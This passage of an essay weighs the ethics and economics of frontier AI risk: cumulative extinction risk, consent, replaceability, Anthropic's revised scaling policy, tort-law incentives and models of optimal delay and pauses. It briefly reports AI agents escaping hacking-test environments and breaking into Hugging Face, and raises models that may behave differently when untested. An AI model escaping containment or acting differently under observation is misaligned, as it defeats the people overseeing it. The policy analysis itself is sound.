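Häggström warns against applying the Faust parameter separately to every release. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he can presumably take another with GPT-6, and other companies can do the same with their own models. After 35 independent releases, the chance that humanity has survived is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%

To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to keep the risk from each one below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

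The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 2% chance that present training methods produce models that turn on people, and that the first sufficiently capable model would reveal whether they do. The total risk is then 2%, however many models follow. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so surviving GPT-5 gives us little evidence about the danger from its successors. The correct total is somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows where.

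Anyone who accepts a limit of 2% should therefore apply it to AI development as a whole, including rivals' work. This is difficult because no single company controls the total. If five companies each use up the full 2%, the total risk will be nearly 10%.

### People who have not agreed

In a discussion on Häggström's Substack, one participant said they would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the potential gains from AI and would seriously consider 20%. The reply was that people should at least be asked for permission "before we set the world on fire". Risking other people's lives for a cure for ageing is much harder to justify than risking one's own.

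Häggström accepts that doctors' rules on informed consent do not carry over to AI, because giving everyone a veto would block every large project. He proposes democratic consent instead, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He believes polls show that most people in Western countries would like to slow the AI race.

Developers could reply that elected governments know about the risk and have chosen to let them continue. Anthropic (2026), explaining its new safety policy, reports that governments now put competitiveness and growth first. But a government's failure to act is weak evidence that its citizens consent, especially if hardly anyone voted on the issue. American voters also cannot consent for people in Kenya or Brazil, who share the danger and have no say over the companies.

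Lack of consent is a strong additional objection to a large risk, but it would not by itself make a tiny one reckless. A small risk from a technology that gave everyone better medicine could pass Hansson's test of a fair system that benefits the people exposed. A 10% or greater risk of death almost certainly could not, and the companies' investors would receive a very large share of the gains.

### "If we stop, others will continue"

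Developers can stop building frontier AI, so the fourth premise is literally true. They reply that stopping would achieve nothing. Häggström lists this among several explanations for their behaviour, along with each company's belief that humanity is safer if that company develops the technology first. He insists that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it.

The argument can reduce the harm for which a company is responsible. But when the possible harm is as large as extinction, rivals would have to replace almost all of the company's contribution to make the rest trivial. Suppose its work directly adds two percentage points to the risk of extinction. If it stopped, rivals would hire its engineers and take over its customers, which would put back 1.5 of those points. The company would therefore make a difference of 0.5 points, or 40 million expected deaths. Even if rivals replaced 99%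 of its contribution, the remaining 0.02 points would mean 1.6 million expected deaths.

If the rivals are more careless, stopping could increase the danger. A company that adds two points of risk but keeps out a competitor that would add three makes the world safer by continuing. But it also has to consider how it affects its rivals' speed. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. By Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later acted on a similar distrust of OpenAI. Each group may have thought the world would be safer with its company in the race, but together they increased the number of competitors.

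Companies can also create the situation that each uses as its excuse. Suppose two companies each gain 10 by continuing, and each one that continues imposes an expected loss of 6 on both of them. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets −6. If both continue, each gets −2. Each company is better off continuing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped than if both continued. A company in this example can't solve the problem by stopping alone, but it could offer to stop if the other does, and it has a poor excuse if it never tries.

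Philosophers have long disagreed about what people who can be replaced in this way should do. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this conclusion was much too hasty, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves and are not just a means of producing the best outcome.

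The law is also unsympathetic to the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. A hired killer cannot defend himself by saying that his employer had another killer waiting. The killer does his victim no good, but George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, would slow weapons research by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone more zealous. Replaceability seems a serious defence only for someone in George's position. An AI company would need evidence that its presence makes the outcome safer, and it would have to be willing to stop if its rivals did. Its leaders have an obvious interest in believing that it meets both conditions, so outsiders should examine their claims carefully.

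### Anthropic's changed commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment applied regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went on with weak safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes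 an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain circumstances involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
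| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

The policy does not state the last row, but it follows from the other three. The situation it describes is probably the most dangerous, since the pressure to hurry is greatest and at least one company has poor safeguards. Anthropic may also often lack the evidence that the first two promises require, because it cannot see inside its rivals' laboratories. It is then free to continue because it is uncertain about competitors, whereas under a precautionary rule uncertainty is usually a reason for restraint.

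Anthropic's argument is weaker because careless companies can use it too. OpenAI had already announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and to stay more protective than the rival. Even so, when several companies reserve the right to adjust their requirements in response to one another, one company's lapse can lower the standard for all of them.

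The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it is arguably more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to leave one in place that it expects to break. The new policy also requires the company to publish regular reports on its models' risks. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies on the claim that it adds little to that risk, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to bring about regulation. Its board and a separate trust must approve any decision in which that claim plays a major role.

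These procedures make Anthropic's use of the argument easier to check, but its managers still judge first whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic could still pause without having promised to, as its decision in August 2026 to hold back some of its riskier training shows, but outsiders have less reason to count on it.

### Deciding on too little evidence

To show that developers are negligent, a critic only has to show that they rely on poor evidence when they could reasonably get better evidence, not that the risk is high.

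Anthropic has admitted that the science of evaluation cannot yet show decisively whether a model has passed a dangerous threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in real laboratories, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

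Developers reply that frontier work produces the evidence, because researchers cannot discover how a new kind of model behaves until somebody builds it. Anthropic argues that a company that stopped would lose the ability to do this research. The reply is partly right, since work on GPT-2 could not have revealed how agents behave when hundreds of them can message one another.

Building frontier models produces evidence about them, but this is a better defence of building them than of building them so quickly. At the present pace, new models keep making the evidence out of date. If a study takes a year and a company releases a new model every four months, the results describe a model that is three generations old. The company could wait for one study to finish before training the next model. Researchers can also study a model without selling it to millions of customers.

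A better defence is that strong safeguards can make some of the missing evidence less important, as a cheap barrier did for Clara's crop. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons misuse for its newest model, although it was not sure that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This was a reasonable response to the missing evidence. But the approach works only if the company knows what to guard against, and it is less convincing for a model that might behave differently when nobody is testing it.

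A company cannot defend itself by saying that its rivals test no more thoroughly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs often lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. If all AI companies were in a hurry, a standard based on their usual practice would be far too low.

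### How the threat of lawsuits discourages investigation

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the threat of damages can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their products. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company's own studies may help a victim prove that its product caused the harm. The studies may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentives, but regulators often force them to run tests. AI developers in the United States face much weaker rules, even though outsiders depend on them for most of the evidence.

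The law may even favour publishing a model's weights, which is riskier than keeping the model on the developer's own servers. Server logs can show that an attacker used the model, but if the weights are public, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough records can lower a company's liability, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said the same. Both views can be right, because records help a company that dealt with the danger it found but hurt one that went ahead anyway. The companies that most need to look for dangers, those that intend to go ahead whatever they find, therefore also have the strongest reason not to look.

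Bankruptcy creates a further problem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer, which is worth $5 billion, can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns below show the cost of the measures plus the expected loss, in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company if it must pay for any harm |
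|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | **60** |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | **400** | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive measures, but a selfish company that must pay for any harm will choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a company that takes enough care pays nothing for harm. This helps if the court would accept the advanced measures as enough care, because a selfish company would spend 50 on them to avoid an expected cost of 60. He thinks the rule would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. That seems too hopeful on his own figures, because a selfish company would not spend 200 to avoid an expected cost of 60.

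Ramakrishnan disagrees with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil about whether courts can treat releasing a model as negligent in itself. Weil argues that negligence law covers only failures to take precautions, so it does not apply to a danger that nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have held drug companies responsible for selling a drug that was too dangerous for anyone to use. A developer who told a jury that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would invite the question of why it released the model. This seems right, and it means that negligence law can in principle require abstention.

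He suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- extra damages for a developer that did not find and disclose the harm it caused;
- extra damages for one that did not employ independent investigators;
- personal liability for directors and officers if a catastrophe follows and they had not employed such investigators;
- penalties for leaving out a safeguard that a comparable developer used.

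Personal liability may be the most useful of these, because directors can otherwise avoid paying for harm if their company goes bankrupt. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for relying on tort law, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. Now that they are emerging, he wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is harmed, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do. That would address the incentive problem more directly, since a company can hardly protect itself by staying ignorant if someone else decides which tests it must run.

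### Companies, executives and single decisions

Recklessness and negligence are better judged decision by decision than across AI developers in general, because the same company can be careful in one decision and careless in another. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. Häggström likens this to the physicists' doubts about the Trinity test. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, since a model with such limited abilities had few plausible ways to end civilisation. For that reason the release was hardly reckless, although more testing would have been easy to justify.

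OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to restart its hacking tests, a day or two after finding that agents had escaped, looks much worse. A short delay would have let the company gather better evidence about how well the tests were isolated, so the decision was probably negligent in Munthe's sense. It may also have been legally reckless if the people who made it understood the danger to outsiders.

Whether OpenAI was negligent in launching GPT-4o in May 2024 depends on disputed facts. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to the model, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety tests to a week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. If the allegations are true, the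 decision was negligent, because OpenAI had already planned the tests and cut them short only to meet a launch date.

A company can also be reckless through a series of decisions that each look tolerable, if every release adds a small risk of extinction and the company never sets a limit on the total. This is the most plausible version of Häggström's charge. It fits his objection to the race as a whole, though it still depends on the disputed first premise. The charge of negligence is easier to support, because the companies admit that their evidence is poor and keep releasing new models before they have finished studying the old ones.

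An executive's blame depends on what he personally knew and could have changed. One who has put the risk of disaster at 25% cannot claim not to have known about it. The argument that his rivals would do worse lessens his blame if he has good evidence for it and seriously works for rules that would bind every company, including his own. An executive whose staff never told him about a warning is less to blame for a decision he made without it. But he helps to decide how warnings reach him, and if he has arranged things so that they seldom do, he is in much the same position as Clifford's shipowner.

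## Should frontier AI be postponed, and until when?

A company can argue that pausing alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. Governments that could delay every developer at once through a well-enforced treaty could not make that argument. To decide when to allow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, they would have to compare what people lose by waiting with how much safer the technology becomes in the meantime.

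### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would end death from every cause. This is wildly optimistic, but it shows how many lives a delay could cost at most. Postponing superintelligence by a year would then cost the lives of

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

of the people now alive. Extinction would kill all of them, so a year's delay pays if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a delay costs nothing in the cases where AI would have killed everyone anyway.)

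| Risk of extinction if AI is launched now | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.75% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 2% | 37.5% |
| 0.75% | All of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% can support a delay even if they expect only modest progress in safety research, whereas someone who puts it at 2%, as Aaronson did, would need to expect a great deal of progress within a year.

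The calculation counts lives rather than years of life, and most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give each of them only ten more years, a year's delay would mean the loss of 600 million years of life. In an extinction, 8 billion people would lose about 40 years each, or 320 billion years, so the break-even reduction in extinction risk falls to about 0.19 percentage points. But delay also prolongs poverty and illness, and leaves people exposed to other catastrophes that AI might prevent.

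The calculation excludes future generations. If their lives count as much as ours, a far smaller reduction in risk justifies a year's delay, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*. The calculation also doesn't show how much a delay would reduce the risk, and economists and philosophers have made very different assumptions about that.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves safety progress out and asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. When they stop, they keep what they have gained. They should go on as long as

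*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

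How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion *γ*, which also determines how much of a suspect good people should consume while they wait for research. If *γ* is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start, because *v* is already above 10% ÷ 2% = 5. Jones admits that he made up both yearly risks, so the useful result is that small changes in the inputs change the answer a lot.

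In his second model, people take a single risk when they adopt AI. With *γ* = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much more goods can improve a life. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%, because the value of extra years of life falls more slowly than the value of extra goods.

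In the case of infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, as one would expect, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. It rises because Jones adds up everyone's welfare and keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population permanently larger. People who don't think a larger population is better in itself have no reason to accept that result.

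A more general limitation is that refusing AI in these models means giving up its benefits permanently. This is the taxi driver's mistake of treating a delay as a loss. Jones recognises this limitation and suggests that people might wait while safety research lowers the risk, then apply his cutoffs once the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code, the model favoured a pause in some cases where the original did not.

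### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Safety can also improve because people find out what the danger is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt AI if it may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that outcome a disaster, but they have in mind things like disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks as well as threats to human survival. In their main example:

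1. Every part of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster.
2. There is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point. If so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
3. When it arrives, about half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Their yearly losses are one to five times what the new technology produces.
4. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. After 20 quiet years the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

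In this model, the best policy is to start adopting the new technology late and then speed up. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years, and by the model's formula no sector should switch for roughly the first 18. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption starts sooner but takes almost 60 years to complete. The better technology spreads more slowly because its capacity for harm grows with its abilities, and because a short delay takes away only a small part of the long-run benefits when these are very large.

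Companies would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments could correct this with taxes that differ by sector. Governments could also do some good by barring AI from the sectors where it could do the most harm until a disaster looks unlikely enough.

All of this depends on an assumption that Arrow and Fisher also made, which is that the information arrives with time alone. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that people might learn more from early use.

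Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people can discover AI is harmful only by using it. His model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, does damage of 40 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Using AI everywhere in the first period is then worth 10 − 12 = −2 in that period, but it reveals the truth. People can then withdraw AI if it is harmful and keep it if it is safe, which adds

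0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3

Adopting AI at once is worth 4.3 in total and never using it is worth 0, so people should adopt it at once even though they expect to lose by it at first. If a laboratory could reveal the truth during the first period, waiting would be worth the full 6.3 and would be the better choice. The two cases have the same benefits, harms and probabilities, and differ only in how people learn.

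For a benefit *b*, damage *d* and a second period that counts for *β* as much as the first, people who can learn only from use should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below

(1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*)

Here that is about 39%, compared with 25% if they could learn nothing. (The January 2024 version of the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its own payoff formula.)

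The case for early use is weaker if people cannot withdraw AI afterwards. With the same figures but a 20% chance of harm, they should start with about 69% of possible uses and extend AI to the rest only if no harm appears. If they could withdraw AI, they should start with all possible uses.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and his argument works well for those harms. A school can stop using a chatbot that makes its pupils learn less, although Acemoglu and Lensman suspect that even stopping may be impossible once the habit of using it has spread. His argument does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left in the second period to use what people learned in the first.

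### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deals with extinction directly but counts only people who are already alive. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers the comparison with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a risk *x* of immediate extinction, launching now gives them more years than never launching if

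(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now only with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. In this model, people should launch once another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to ordinary deaths in that year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about eight months and launch at a risk of nearly 19%. They should wait 2.6 years if it halves each year. If research doesn't reduce the risk, they should launch at once, unless disaster is almost certain.

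These waits are short partly because Bostrom assumes that one in 40 people (2.5%) dies every year, a simplification that gives people 40 more years on average. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most deaths come late in life. The table below applies his method with other death rates, always starting from a risk of 20%.

| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if the risk halves each year |
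|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| People now alive, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | About 11 years | About 4 years |
| Only whether humanity survives | 0.1% | About 29 years | About 7 years |

The last row again assumes a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% from other dangers, which a successful AI would remove. Binder (2021) weighs the same two risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and also concludes that selfish people should accept a higher risk from AI than would be best for humanity. The 11 years in the middle row are somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the correction raises the figure from months to years without counting any future people.

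People who are old, ill or poor would gain more than others from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. Bostrom also considers the view that a life of about 70 years is already full, which would lengthen the best delay because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He rejects this view because people restored to youth would probably want to go on living.

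A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting years of life leaves out existing people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. The reply was that people also want their parents to have happy lives, which is a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. This answers the concern about families better than the concern about the world ending, since plenty of people would give up some years of their own lives to avoid being the last generation.

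Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that researchers should finish the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. He expects them to make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to work on. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. In that scenario, the pause should last 3.6 months if the risk is 5% when it begins, or 1.3 years if the risk is 20%.

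The burst of progress is plausible, but Bostrom chose its size himself. A more serious problem is that the models place all the danger at launch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a superintelligent system might likewise cause the most harm before anyone had decided to deploy it. In that case, racing to build the system would bring the danger forward, and the planned pause would come too late. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration that he thinks the paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom warns that his models leave out future generations and do not by themselves justify any policy.

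### Why the models disagree

| | What a delay achieves | Whether people can undo a mistake | Whose welfare counts | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Nothing | No | Present and future people | Use AI only if the risk is below a cutoff |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time reveals harm | In about half of sectors | Present and future consumers | Adopt slowly, over decades |
| Gans | Nothing, because only use reveals harm | Yes in one version, no in another | Society in two periods | Adopt early if people can withdraw AI |
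| Bostrom | Research lowers the risk | No | People now alive | Build quickly, then pause before deployment |

Governments can apply different models to different kinds of AI. A new office assistant that runs on its developer's servers is close to Gans's reversible case, and most of its faults will show up only when people use it. Published weights are closer to his irreversible case, or to the sectors that cannot switch back. For a system that could end humanity, neither kind of learning from experience is acceptable, and the decision depends on how fast researchers can make it safer by other means.

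That speed is probably the hardest thing to estimate. Nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, so nobody can measure how much it fell last year. Researchers can count smaller things, such as how often agents escape from a test environment, but linking those counts to extinction takes judgement. If the governments cannot tell whether the risk is falling by 10% a year or by 1%, they should be wary of any model that gives the best delay to the nearest month.

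### How the proposed pauses would end

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. According to the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, no discernible pause followed.

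The letter gave the pause a minimum length and a task, which is better than a date alone. But six months was very little time to meet the standard of proof that criminal courts use, and the passage that set out the pause did not explain what should happen if the rules were not ready. If a government had extended the pause until they were, it might have lasted for decades.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would have no fixed end date. Requiring public support addresses consent, which all four models leave out. Requiring scientific consensus is sensible before anyone takes a risk with humanity, but experts disagree so widely about that risk that they may never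 reach one. The condition also doesn't specify who would judge whether they had. Governments would have to name the judges and, as with any moratorium, permit and fund the research that could end the ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By Bostrom's account, they want an open-ended treaty against advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They seem to hope that people will build superintelligence after a very long delay. Even Bostrom's model supports waiting for decades if disaster is nearly certain and safety research is slow, so they disagree with him at least as much about the facts as about ethics.

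Dario Amodei asked for something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Unlike a ban, a slower pace needs no end date, but it does need a speed limit, and someone has to decide when to raise or lower it. The evaluators could supply some of the evidence for those decisions.

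Bostrom compares pauses by who imposes them, which also affects how they end. A pause by the leading developer alone ends when a competitor catches up, but a worldwide ban has no such natural end because it stops every competitor too. As an intermediate option, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

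He also models a pause in which people test the system, launching soon if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. In his scenarios, this does only slightly better than any fixed delay, because he assumes the tests are weak. The result supports the kind of reassessment Munthe wants, in which governments extend a moratorium only if the benefits of another year's delay outweigh the losses. If safety research has stalled for good, governments have to answer Jones's question of whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and they should abstain if it isn't.

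### The case against slowing down

Postponing AI has drawbacks besides the deaths that earlier progress might have prevented. Gans points to studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially less experienced ones, and warns that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after suppliers faced the risk of being held liable for more harm. A delay also leaves people exposed to the dangers of existing AI, such as its use in cyberattacks, without the better defences that more advanced AI might provide.

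Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, some of which arise because real governments control less than the ones imagined here. Development may move to secret programmes or to countries that refuse to join, and a national security exemption may shift it to the military. A government that expects this should hesitate before restricting only its own companies. These risks are also a reason to negotiate a treaty with inspections, and they are not an objection to such a treaty if the treaty works.

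A pause could cause other problems even if every country obeyed it. If it comes too early, researchers may have nothing relevant to study, and people who find it pointless may refuse to pause again when it matters. A state could use the inspectors and police who enforce the pause to oppress its citizens. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, the first systems afterwards may be far more capable than the last ones before it. For example, if the computing power available for a training run doubled every year, the first run after a three-year pause could be eight times as large as the last one before it, and nobody would have been able to learn from runs of intermediate size. Governments could reduce this danger by letting developers increase the size of their runs only in steps after the pause, with tests at each step.

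Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and they cannot all happen together, since a pause that everyone ignores will not also last forever. Clark (2026) summarizes Bostrom's view in *Import AI 445* as saying that a pause might make sense at the very end but is risky. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would lose business in a long pause.

The worry that a temporary ban will become permanent is harder to dismiss. Governments could write the treaty so that the ban lapses unless they vote to renew it. This would stop the ban from becoming permanent by default, but a deadlocked vote would legalise a technology that most governments might still consider too dangerous. If the ban instead continues until they vote to lift it, a deadlock delays any benefits of AI by a year, and they can then vote again. For a risk of extinction, the second rule seems better, provided that the treaty guarantees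 the vote and funds the research governments will need to make the decision.
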